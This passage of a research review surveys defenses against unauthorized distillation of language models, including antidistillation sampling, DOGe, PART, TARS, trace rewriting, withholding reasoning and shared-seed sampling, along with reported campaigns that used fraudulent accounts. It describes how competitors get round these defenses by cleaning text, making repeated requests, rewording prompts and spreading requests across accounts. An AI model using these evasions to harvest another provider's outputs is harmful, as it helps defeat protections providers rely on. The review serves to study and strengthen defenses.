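Libon and colleagues repeated the school mathematics test of antidistillation sampling with the same models and the same 5,231 questions, but varied what the competitor could do. They looked mainly at settings where the teacher still answered at least 70% of questions correctly.

| Assumed competitor | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| One request per question, trains on the text as it comes | Below its undistilled baseline when the defense is strong |
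| One request per question, cleans the text first | Above its baseline at every strength in this range |
| Cleans the text and makes at least twice as many requests | Almost as good as with undefended text at the three lowest strengths |
| Also has one extra option in the provider's interface | Almost as good as with undefended text at every strength, given enough requests |

The cleaning was simple and required no knowledge of how the defense worked. Some providers offer the interface option, and others have removed it. So the strongest evidence against version 2, a student that performed below its baseline, depended on a trainer that didn't look at its own data. Nearly all earlier tests of output-level defenses, including those in Jiang's DistillGuard, assumed such a trainer.

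It may seem unfair to let the competitor make more requests than there are questions. Libon and colleagues answer that a defense which makes the teacher wrong more often also forces honest customers to ask again. If each attempt is right with probability p, and attempts are independent, the average number of attempts needed for a correct answer is

1 / p

If a defended answer is right 80% of the time, a customer needs an average of 1.25 attempts to get a right answer, and it is reasonable to allow the competitor the same number. For 5,231 questions, the competitor could then make about 6,540 requests. At 70%, the average rises to 1.43 attempts. A stronger defense makes ordinary customers send more requests, so a competitor can also send more without standing out.

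Some questions are hard for the teacher every time, so real attempts are not independent. Libon and colleagues therefore counted how many attempts the teacher needed. Their estimate is too low because they left out the questions that the teacher failed 16 times in a row, which were less than 10% of the total. Even so, allowing a competitor that many extra requests brought the student almost back to its undefended score at the higher strengths of the defense. The same kind of allowance barely changed the student's score when the teacher was undefended, so the extra requests helped by undoing the defense.

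The calculation assumes that both parties can recognize a wrong answer. The test used questions with known answers, but a customer who asks the teacher something new may not notice a mistake, and the defense then harms that customer more than having to make a second request would. A competitor asking new questions may also miss mistakes. Providers could also try to make repeated requests less informative. Hartman and colleagues describe one such method, lossless anti-distillation sampling, which coordinates the randomness in answers across accounts.

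If a defense leaves every final answer correct and spoils only the reasoning, a customer who wants the answer has no reason to ask the same question again. By Libon's standard, the competitor would get one request per question.

### Defenses meant to keep the answer correct

The defense DOGe changes the teacher itself by retraining only its last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities. The training aims to keep the teacher solving the task while making its probabilities differ as much as possible from those of a proxy student. Product of experts instead moves the teacher toward a proxy. Both methods can hinder a passive student, which suggests that researchers don't yet have a good theory of what makes a text valuable for training.

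*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that DOGe preserved the teacher's reasoning ability but lowered student performance by only 4.38%. DOGe also degrades the text. Hartman and colleagues show a trace in which the phrase "savings account vertical straight line" appears in an otherwise plausible solution. DOGe's developers tested it on passive students. A provider would have to retrain the layer to make the defense stronger or weaker, so it can't easily vary the defense from one customer to another.

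Jiayu Ding and colleagues introduced PART, also in 2025. It rewrites a finished trace by removing passages in which the teacher talks to itself and putting the conclusion of each step before the reasoning that supports it. A reader can follow an argument in either order, but a student that learns the new order has to state each result before it has written the working that would help it get there. According to *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, PART keeps the meaning better than other defenses do but has only a limited effect on students. PART's developers, too, trained passive students. PART perhaps comes closest of these defenses to changing form without content, so its weak effect is some support for version 3.

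Hartman and colleagues worry that a competitor will notice the alteration. If a small model can tell defended traces from normal ones, the trainer can discard or replace the defended ones. To keep the defense hidden, they define the provider's problem so that any released collection of traces must stay within a set KL divergence of what the undefended teacher would write. Allouah and colleagues use the same kind of limit to protect readers.

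Antidistillation sampling and DOGe can alter a text at any token. TARS, Hartman and colleagues' method of deleting sentences, is more selective:

1. The software runs the teacher over a finished trace and finds the sentences to which the model pays most attention while it processes much later ones.
2. It sorts these sentences by type, such as planning, expressing doubt, checking, recalling a fact or calculating.
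3. It deletes up to k of them, beginning with doubt, planning and checking, and leaves the description of the problem and the final answer in place.

A larger k hinders students more but makes the gaps easier to notice. The method needs no proxy student, so it doesn't depend on a guess about the competitor's model. Hartman and colleagues report that it consistently hindered distillation in tests with two teachers, three question sets and four students of one to three billion weights, while the teacher's answers stayed the same. This result is clearer evidence against version 3 for passive students than antidistillation sampling provides, because readers keep both the correct answers and most of the working.

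The formula allows the competitor to use any training procedure, but the students in the experiments were passive. The alterations are hard to detect, which protects the defense against a trainer that sorts traces into good and bad. This offers less protection against a trainer that has a capable model fill in missing steps in every trace, altered or not.

### Rewriting the whole trace

The largest effects on students come from trace rewriting, the method of Ma, Yeoh and colleagues. The teacher generates an ordinary trace, and a separate language model rewrites it before the customer sees it. In the simplest version, the rewriting model is instructed to make the trace unhelpful for distillation but keep the correct final answer.

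Ma and colleagues searched for a better instruction over five rounds. In each round, they had a language model propose several instructions, trained three proxy students on text generated with each one, and scored the instructions by how much the students' accuracy dropped. The winning instruction asks for an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that makes the reasoning less clear to non-specialists.

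The teacher had seven billion weights, and the rewriting model had 120 billion. In school mathematics, rewriting raised the accuracy of the teacher's answers from 88.8% to 91.6% because the larger model corrected some of the mistakes. The table shows the accuracy of passive students in percent, including those trained on final answers without reasoning.

| Test and student | Ordinary traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
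|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

Larger students, with four and eight billion weights, also did worse when trained on rewritten traces. This seems at first to be what defenders have been looking for, since customers get more correct answers and a competitor gains almost nothing from training on the traces.

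Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten school mathematics traces published by Ma and colleagues. Rewriting had cut the median length from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the traces had five words or fewer. Most were therefore little more than an answer, which explains why students trained on them did hardly better than students trained on answers alone. The result shows that students do much worse when the provider removes the reasoning, but not that a provider can make an explanation useless for training while keeping it useful to readers.

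In another test that supports this reading, Ma and colleagues had the teacher solve the problems directly in the same dense, technical language, without a rewriting step. Students trained on those traces came within 3% of students trained on ordinary ones, so the obscure vocabulary was evidently not enough to keep them from learning.

The size of the rewriting model also affects the results. With a rewriting model as small as the teacher, the teacher's accuracy was almost unchanged at 88.1%, and the Llama student scored 30.2% instead of 8.6%. When the teacher and the rewriting model had 120 billion weights each, the teacher again kept its accuracy, and the student's score fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. So rewriting can harm students even when the rewriting model is no larger than the teacher, but improving the outputs for customers seems to require a larger one.

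Ma and colleagues had a language model rate 150 competition mathematics traces from 1 to 5 on how well the steps connect, how natural the text is and how easy it is to follow.

| Traces | Overall | Readability | Naturalness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.01 | 3.96 | 4.12 | 3.97 |
| Rewritten, best instruction | 3.83 | 3.73 | 3.86 | 3.90 |
| Rewritten, simple instruction | 3.09 | 3.06 | 3.03 | 3.19 |
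| Antidistillation sampling | 2.71 | 2.66 | 2.31 | 3.12 |
| DOGe | 2.40 | 2.26 | 2.03 | 2.91 |

The low ratings for antidistillation sampling and DOGe are consistent with other researchers' finding that both methods produce broken text. Traces from both methods often repeat themselves, and the repetition starts early in those from DOGe. The ratings weaken any refutation of version 3 that relies only on teacher accuracy, because the text had lost much of its value for anyone who wanted to read the reasoning.

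Traces rewritten with the best instruction got almost the same rating as ordinary traces. This rating comes from competition mathematics, so the published two-word traces don't affect it. If people agreed with the rating, the fall from 44.2% to 13.7% would refute version 3 for passive students by a wide margin. But a language model has no trouble with obscure technical words, whereas the instruction deliberately makes the text harder for ordinary readers, and nobody in this experiment asked such readers whether they could follow it.

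Ma and colleagues also tested two adaptive trainers. One paraphrased the traces with an older program, and the other gave more weight to the most informative steps. Both lowered the students' accuracy further. Neither used a capable language model to restore the text, the method that worked against Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defense. Where only two words remain, such a model would have to solve the problem itself.

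Version 2 holds even in this case. The comparison leaves out the undistilled baseline, but Allouah and colleagues tested the same Llama model without further training, and it scored about 1% on both sets of questions. The students trained on rewritten traces scored above 8%, although some of that may be due to learning the answer format. More importantly, the rewritten text contained more correct answers than the original, so the defense gave a competitor better labels.

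## Whether an answer still teaches when the reasoning is withheld

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, student models trained on bare answers did about as badly as those trained on rewritten traces. A provider could therefore withhold the reasoning, which is the part of the output that teaches a student most, and customers who don't need it would lose nothing.

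Many customers don't need long reasoning traces. Bhambri and colleagues found that traces from DeepSeek's R1 improved student models more than summaries of them did, but that people found the summaries easier to follow. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compares the same kinds of trace and reports that people who read R1's traces rated their mental load at 4.59 out of 5. Customers who supervise a model's work need its reasoning, but many others would probably prefer the summary.

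A provider that hides the reasoning trace still has to send the answer, which may itself contain a good deal of reasoning. A user who asks for a number doesn't need the steps that led to it, but a proof consists of its steps, so the provider has to send them even if it withholds the teacher model's failed attempts.

### Nine simple defenses compared

In the DistillGuard experiments, Jiang compared removing the working from a teacher model's answers with other simple defenses. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model about half its size that could already follow instructions. The teacher's separate reasoning mode was off, so the defense removed working that was part of the ordinary answer.

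Jiang collected one answer to each of 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Each defense setting produced a different version of these answers, and Jiang trained a separate student on each version. The table gives each student's percentage scores on 500 competition mathematics problems and 164 Python problems, and its conversation score from 1 to 10. The last column shows the average percentage by which the defense lowered the teacher's own scores.

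| Defense | Mathematics | Code | Conversation | Teacher's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Light rewording | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0 |
| Moderate rewording | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4 |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8 |
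| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1 |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6 |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4 |

Heavier rewording did not consistently harm students more, and Jiang treats the differences as noise. It did lower the teacher's code score by 9–12%, because the rewording model sometimes broke a working program.

Jiang had the teacher deliberately answer some of the problems wrong. With 30% of the answers wrong, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63, but its mathematics score fell by only 1.2 points. The teacher's own mathematics score fell by nearly a quarter, so this defense hurt customers far more than it hurt the competitor.

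Removing the working was the only change that had a large effect, and only in mathematics. The student scored 31.4%, which Jiang describes as substantially worse than before distillation, without giving the earlier score. Jiang attributes the drop to bare answers teaching the student to skip steps. Writing out the working lets a model use each step to compute the next, which it can't do if it answers at once.

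However, the same defense lowered the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change the final answer, so the procedure may also have lost or garbled many answers, or left them in a form the grading program couldn't read. If the student was trained on data with the same fault, its low score isn't due only to the missing reasoning.

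The code results are also hard to interpret without the starting score. The student trained on functions without explanatory comments solved 93.9% of the Python problems, four problems more than the student trained on undefended answers. Either it learned just as much from the functions alone, or it had little left to learn from this teacher.

Jiang tested only one teacher and one student, from related Qwen families, and notes that distillation between unrelated models may be harder. The student was also passive, and its trainer asked each question only once.

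### When the product is the worked solution

Jiang suggests that these defenses work less well for code because a program contains the logic of its own solution. If a customer asks for a function that sorts a list, the provider has to deliver the steps that sort it. The same is largely true of proofs, essays and explanations. By contrast, the answer 999,000 reveals almost nothing about how to calculate the distance Jack drives.

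*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that a result alone can convey little of the method behind it. A model had to solve arithmetic problems in base 9, where 12 − 4 = 7. A copy of the model acted as the teacher, and was given either a full solution or only the result before it wrote its own solution. When the teacher was given full solutions, the trained student did between 7% and 89% of its calculations in base 9, depending on how closely the teacher's weights followed the student's during training. When the teacher was given only results, the student's share stayed below 4% in every setting. With only the correct result, the teacher didn't work in base 9 either.

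Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, measured how much a trace adds when the student already gets an ordinary written answer. Their teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, answered 1.3 million general prompts once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They trained students on one set of answers or the other. Each pair in the table gives the average score after training on plain answers, then the average score after training on answers with traces.

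| Type of question | Student with 0.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 24.9 → 41.3 | 52.2 → 64.7 | 66.1 → 74.2 |
| General, multiple choice | 49.6 → 43.5 | 72.0 → 75.6 | 82.3 → 90.4 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 17.7 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 55.4 | 53.6 → 74.7 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 28.6 → 29.9 | 60.3 → 70.9 | 76.2 → 90.9 |

Traces usually helped a lot, so ordinary answers don't fully replace them. But the comparison probably overstates what a competitor loses when a provider hides its traces, because the teacher likely gave worse answers with its reasoning mode off. A provider that hides the trace still sells the answer the teacher reached by reasoning.

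A competitor also has ways to make up for missing traces. The traces were 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers, so training on them took more compute. With the same training compute, Boizard and colleagues got better results from a larger student trained on plain answers than from a smaller one trained on traces, although the gap narrowed as the students grew. A competitor doesn't need a trace for every answer, either. Students kept most of their gain in open-ended mathematics when only the last quarter of their training examples had traces.

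The value of the reasoning also varies between tasks with equally short answers. In *From Detection to Understanding* (2026), a model that learned to analyze unusual traffic events averaged 52.9% after training on answers alone and 53.9% after training on answers with reasoning. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), models learned to weigh conflicting evidence and to refuse when they shouldn't answer. Including reasoning in their training data raised the quality of their answers by 12 points for one model and 17 for another. Hiding the reasoning would protect a provider much more in the second case than in the first.

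### Training on summaries

Allouah and colleagues tested whether a student can learn from the summaries that some providers show in place of the full reasoning. The teachers were three commercial models. The student was the same three-billion-weight Llama model as in their other experiments, and it trained passively. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Training data | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
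|---|---|---|
| None (undistilled baseline) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Summaries from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Summaries from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

In school mathematics, the summaries were almost as useful as the open teacher's full traces, which had brought this student to 57.2% in the same paper. A summary of a four-step problem can contain all four steps. It is less clear how well summaries would work for a problem that took the teacher hours, because they would have to leave out nearly everything. Some researchers have also trained a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summaries and answers a provider releases.

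Training on bare answers helped the student model very little in school mathematics, but in competition mathematics it produced between two thirds and nine tenths of the gain that training on summaries did. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since the untrained student scored close to zero.

For customers who want only a number, the school results are good evidence against version 3, the claim that a student gains as much from an altered output as from the original. These customers lose nothing when the provider withholds the working, but a passive student loses almost all of its gain. These results are also easier to interpret than those from rewritten traces, because nobody has to judge whether a strangely worded explanation still helps the reader.

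### Answers and verdicts as training signals

A trainer who has only answers might ask a model to write reasoning that leads to them, but training on that reasoning can make the student model worse. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students scored 16.2 points lower on competition mathematics when the model that wrote their training solutions had seen the answers first. Such a model tends to state the answer early instead of deriving it, and the students learn to do the same. Training on solutions written without seeing the answer barely changed the student's score, which was 95.2% before and 95.1% after.

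Answers are more useful as labels for a student's own attempts. A program gives each of several attempts at a question a reward r, which is 1 if the result matches the teacher's answer and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

In simplified form, the training step moves the weights in the direction

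Σ Aᵢ · ∇ ln p(yᵢ | x)

where yᵢ is the student's attempt number i at question x. If one attempt in four is correct, its A is 1.73 and that of each wrong attempt is −0.58. Training makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely. A teacher's answer of one or two tokens can thus determine what the student learns from attempts that are hundreds of tokens long.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a student model first trained on a mixture of examples, only some of which contained full reasoning. Once the researchers began rewarding correct answers, it quickly caught up with the best student trained entirely on full reasoning and began to write longer reasoning.

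Inserting some wrong answers may not prevent this kind of training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that in most settings, models trained with up to 30% of the answer key wrong did nearly as well as those trained with a correct one. The largest share of wrong answers in DistillGuard is also 30%.

Part of the benefit, however, comes from practice, not from the teacher. *Better, Faster* (2026) replaced the answer key with whichever answer the student itself gave most often, and the average gain was still 6.14%, slightly less than with correct answers. Measuring what the teacher adds would require comparing the student with one that practiced on the same questions without the teacher's answers.

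Answers also help less with problems far beyond the student's reach. According to *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), rewarding correct answers makes a student more accurate but doesn't widen the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. A teacher's text can widen that range if it contains knowledge the student lacks. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that when students are unlikely to reach a correct answer alone, rewarding each step that resembles an expert's works better. Withholding the reasoning therefore protects a provider best on the hardest problems, where its model is probably also furthest ahead.

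A verdict given without reasons can still help train another model. Suppose a customer sends a teacher model two drafts of a letter and asks which is better, and it replies "the second". A student model would learn almost nothing by imitating that reply, but a competitor can have the student write both drafts and reward it for the one the teacher prefers. Verdicts can be used to teach both what somebody can demonstrate and what people can only judge, while imitation, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, can teach only what somebody can demonstrate.

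In one experiment in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a student model using only a teacher's scores. The student, which had four billion weights, made eight attempts at each of about 17,000 mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave each of the roughly 136,000 attempts a single score, which served as the reward. The student's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from 24.2% to 62.5%, although the student had not imitated any of the teacher's text.

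The student probably had much of this ability already. In the mode where it reasons at length before answering, it scored 70.4% before training and 72.5% after. Training on the verdicts may mainly have taught it to reason more thoroughly in its ordinary mode. On graduate-level science questions, the training improved its score by less than one point in either mode.

In another comparison, Hong and colleagues used an open Qwen model as the teacher. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text raised its AIME accuracy by only 2.5 points, to 26.7%. The student reached 63.3% when the teacher instead compared its own answers with the student's attempts, wrote a list of criteria and graded the attempts against it. The instructions ruled out criteria that reward the teacher's wording or style, so a provider that changed only the style of its answers would probably do little to hinder a competitor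 who trained this way.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a method of unauthorized distillation in which competitors ask a model to score other models' outputs and explain how it judges them. A provider can withhold the explanation from customers who want only a score, but it can't withhold or falsify the score without failing those customers.

### Services that return no text

Sometimes a customer wants a model to do something and has no use for any text. For example, if someone asks a travel service to book a convenient flight, a model can compare the options, fill in the airline's forms and pay. The customer needs only the seat, so the provider can withhold everything the model wrote while booking it.

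Taken literally, the claim doesn't apply to this service, because the customer receives no model output that a student model could train on. But the booking reveals which flight the model chose. If eight flights were available, the choice carries at most 3 bits, and a competitor who knows the options can use it as a training label.

Records of choices can be valuable training data. *Vela* (2026) trained a model on records of what users did, then applied reinforcement learning. The model scored 66.2 on the project's own benchmark, compared with 58.5 for a model that had the same reinforcement learning without the earlier training. The records were of people's behavior, so the result only suggests that a booking model's choices might be useful too.

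Even if they were, a student trained on them would learn which flights to prefer but not how to operate an airline's website, which may be the harder skill. Collecting the data would also be expensive because each example requires a real booking.

A competitor can learn much more if the model works in the customer's own browser, where the customer can record every click, search and correction. Allouah and colleagues include such sequences of actions among the outputs that a competitor could collect for imitation. If the model works on the provider's servers and reports only that it has booked the flight the customer specified, the report is useful to the customer, but a competitor can learn little from it except that the booking succeeded. Version 2 is therefore implausible for a service of this kind.

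A service that returns no text can still provide training data. A spam filter doesn't write anything to its users, but every message it sorts is a labeled example that could be used to train another filter. With software, how much training data customers get depends on what they buy. Someone who only needs a working program can use it on the provider's servers without seeing most of the code, but someone who has to maintain the program needs the code itself, which can be used to train another model.

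## One useful answer against a large collection of answers

The claim is about any single output, but a student model trains on a collection, whose value depends on how much the outputs repeat each other. If ten thousand customers ask how long to boil an egg, each gets a useful answer, but a student model learns little from the last nine thousand answers. A provider could therefore try to make the collection repetitive without making any answer less useful to the customer.

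### Answers that share their randomness

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*. Their method targets a collector who spreads requests over hundreds of accounts so that each looks like an ordinary customer's.

Suppose again that the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.7 and "therefore" 0.3. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "so" if the number is below 0.7. It gets its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. The prompt and the seed together therefore determine the answer:

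x = G(q, ε)

where q is the prompt, ε the random numbers and G the teacher. Normally every request gets a fresh seed.

In the simplest version of the defense, the seed depends only on how many requests the account has made. The first request from every account gets the same secret seed, the second gets another, and so on. A customer with one account never gets the same seed twice, so the answers are independent and have the same probabilities as before. But if two accounts send the same prompt as their first request, they get the same answer word for word.

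Suppose a collector sends one prompt from 50 accounts. With ordinary sampling, about 35 of the answers contain "so", and the collector's estimate of the teacher's probability is typically off by about 0.06. With shared seeds, all 50 answers contain the same word, and a student trained on them learns that the teacher always uses that word. The typical error rises to 0.46, about seven times as large, because the 50 answers contain no more information than one.

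Sharing random numbers between a question about eggs and a question about taxes would achieve little. The full method therefore groups prompts by meaning:

1. The software turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the nearest of many groups, called buckets.
2. It counts how many prompts this account has sent in that bucket so far.
3. It computes the seed from the bucket and the count, using a secret function.
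4. The teacher writes the answer with that seed.

If algebra is one bucket, every account's third algebra question gets the same seed. The answers differ because the questions do, but they tend to reflect the same choices where the questions are similar.

The method is "lossless" only for someone who uses one account. If thirty pupils each ask for a story idea from their own accounts, they might all get the same idea. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who test a model from many accounts would see less variety, and suggest giving them separate access.

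### What the guarantee covers

Let K be the number of accounts and T the number of requests from each. Diao and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory about the gap between a student's average loss on its training examples and its average loss on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training loss underestimates or overestimates the loss on new examples by no more than about

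2R(n) + B · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of independent examples and B is the largest possible loss. R(n) measures how well the student could fit pure noise, and usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With ordinary sampling, n is K · T. In the simplest version of the defense, n is T, because the other accounts add only copies. The limit is then √K times as large.

A larger upper limit doesn't by itself prove that the student does worse. Diao and colleagues reply that classical results show that limits of this form are tight up to constant factors. Even so, the result concerns how reliably a student generalizes, not whether it beats its undistilled baseline, and a student with T independent examples can still learn from them.

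A collector whose prompts fall into N buckets can get at most N · T different seeds, however many accounts they have. The guarantee replaces K · T with N · T and adds terms for the differences between prompts in the same bucket. It therefore predicts a large effect only if accounts far outnumber buckets. That is plausible for a collector who wants one narrow skill, but much less so for one who wants to copy everything the teacher can do.

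### Tests with pictures, mathematics and code

Diao and colleagues first tested the method on models that generate pictures of objects from ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. They collected a million pictures across 50 simulated accounts and used them to train a student with 31 million weights, compared with the teacher's 777 million. They varied how much of the randomness the accounts shared and how often the software put a prompt in the right bucket. The picture score in the table compares the student's pictures with real ones, and a lower score is better.

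| Randomness shared | Prompts in the right bucket | Student's picture score | Student's loss on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.50 | 0.340 |
| 70% | 70% | 9.20 | 0.346 |
| 90% | 90% | 21.09 | 0.366 |
| All | All | 29.8 | 0.848 |

A user with one account got pictures that scored 2.06, about as good as the undefended teacher's. With full sharing, the student was probably memorizing its training pictures, since its loss on them fell to 0.130, well below the 0.301 of the student trained on ordinary samples. But at 70% sharing, the defense hardly hurt the student's performance.

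Each bucket held four kinds of object, so ImageNet's thousand kinds would fill 250 buckets. That is more than the 50 accounts, so the guarantee doesn't explain the result, but the number of seeds does. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent 80 prompts to each bucket, and all 50 accounts got the same 80 seeds there. The million pictures would then have come from only 20,000 seeds.

For text, the teacher was a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning mode off. It reworded each training problem nine times, and the researchers collected its answers to all ten versions. With the defense on, prompts in the same bucket shared a seed 70% of the time. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent and the share of the ordinary gain that remained.

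| Test and student | Undistilled baseline | Ordinary answers | Shared seeds | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| School mathematics, DeepSeek-Math (7 billion) | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| Competition mathematics, DeepSeek-Math | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| Python problems, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

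This is the clearest evidence so far against version 3 (equal gain), at least for passive students and collections gathered over many accounts, because a reader with one account gets exactly what the undefended teacher would have given. It isn't evidence against version 3 for a single answer. The defended teacher draws that answer with the usual probabilities, so one training step on it is worth as much on average as before. The result is also consistent with version 2 (some gain), since every student kept more than half of its gain.

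The comparison doesn't include a student trained on just one answer to each problem. If that student did as well as those trained with shared seeds, the defense would only have removed the benefit of asking each question ten times. A collector with ten times as many different problems would probably lose much less, because shared random numbers have little effect on answers to unrelated questions. A trainer who uses the answers only as labels would also lose little, since the teacher is right as often as before.

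Diao and colleagues write that a collector who worked out the buckets could adapt by sending all similar questions through one account, where every seed is different, or by rewording them so that they land in different buckets. But an account that sends thousands of questions on one subject would be easier to detect. The researchers think working out the buckets would be very hard, but note that this difficulty doesn't guarantee security.

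### How many examples distillation needs

A provider that limits how many different answers a collector gets would want to know how many are enough. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proves that the number can be very small in an idealized case. The teacher f gives each input x a label, and the student g has to come from some allowed class of models. Distillation succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

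P[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε

for inputs drawn from the distribution that matters. If the allowed class makes it possible to match any teacher of the given kind to any desired accuracy, then a sufficient number of examples is

n = ln(1/δ) / ε, rounded up

For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, this is ln(20) / 0.05, or 60 examples. The size of the two models makes no difference.

The proof puts all possible inputs in a list. For any point in the list, the allowed class contains a student that agrees with the teacher on everything up to that point. The algorithm draws 60 inputs, finds the one furthest down the list, and picks a student that agrees with the teacher at least that far. This student can be wrong only about inputs further down. If those made up more than 5% of the inputs that occur in practice, the chance of 60 random draws missing them all would be less than 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%.

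To pick that student, the algorithm needs the answer the teacher would give to every input up to that point, including inputs that were never drawn. The theorem therefore assumes that the algorithm has the teacher itself, for example its weights, and unlimited computing time. The 60 examples only show which inputs matter. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the algorithm needs no examples, because the allowed class must include an exact copy of the teacher. A competitor that buys text has neither the teacher nor unlimited computing time.

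The number of examples needed can also be very large if no allowed student matches the teacher. Boix-Adserà constructs a case in which the teacher gives every input the same label, but finding a student within one percentage point of the best allowed one takes at least a quarter as many examples as there are possible inputs.

A different classical result covers a learner who sees only labeled examples and picks a student that fits them all. If the class contains a perfect match, a sufficient number of examples is

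( ln(number of possible students) + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

A student model with three billion 16-bit weights can take 2 to the power of 48 billion forms, so the formula gives about 665 billion examples for the same 5% error. Real distillation starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, so neither 60 nor 665 billion describes the number of examples it needs. Li and colleagues' student model gained 9.6 points in mathematics from only 4,618 reasoning traces.

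The choice of questions matters too. Boix-Adserà considers a network with d yes-or-no inputs whose output depends on only k of them. Computer scientists conjecture that learning such a function from noisy random examples takes at least about dᵏ operations, which is 10¹⁵ operations if 5 of 1,000 inputs matter. Someone who can choose what to ask the trained network needs only about 130 questions, up to a constant factor. Answers alone are less helpful for decision trees, which reach a label through a series of yes-or-no tests. Recovering the tree from its answers is NP-hard, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist. Boix-Adserà's faster method also uses the network's internal activations, which a provider doesn't sell.

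### The size of reported campaigns

Real collections are far larger than those in most experiments. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger campaigns.

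| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Known accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at its peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

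These counts include more than answers for a student to imitate. For example, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved replies for training. The same text then served both a customer and a model developer, as the claim describes, though saving a reply doesn't prove that it improved a model. Customers need many different things, so their requests would fall into many buckets, and shared seeds would probably do little to make the replies less useful for training.

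In the February 2026 article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, estimates the size of these collections in tokens. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the campaigns that Anthropic reported that month would have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly for MiniMax. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. With the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's later campaign would have produced 1.5 to 3.8 trillion, more than the trillion that Patel guessed might capture most of what a leading model can do.

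These figures may already be out of date. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) puts the reduction in harvested data at around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that attackers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's shrank by the same proportion, it would still collect 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges.

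### How far imitation carries a student

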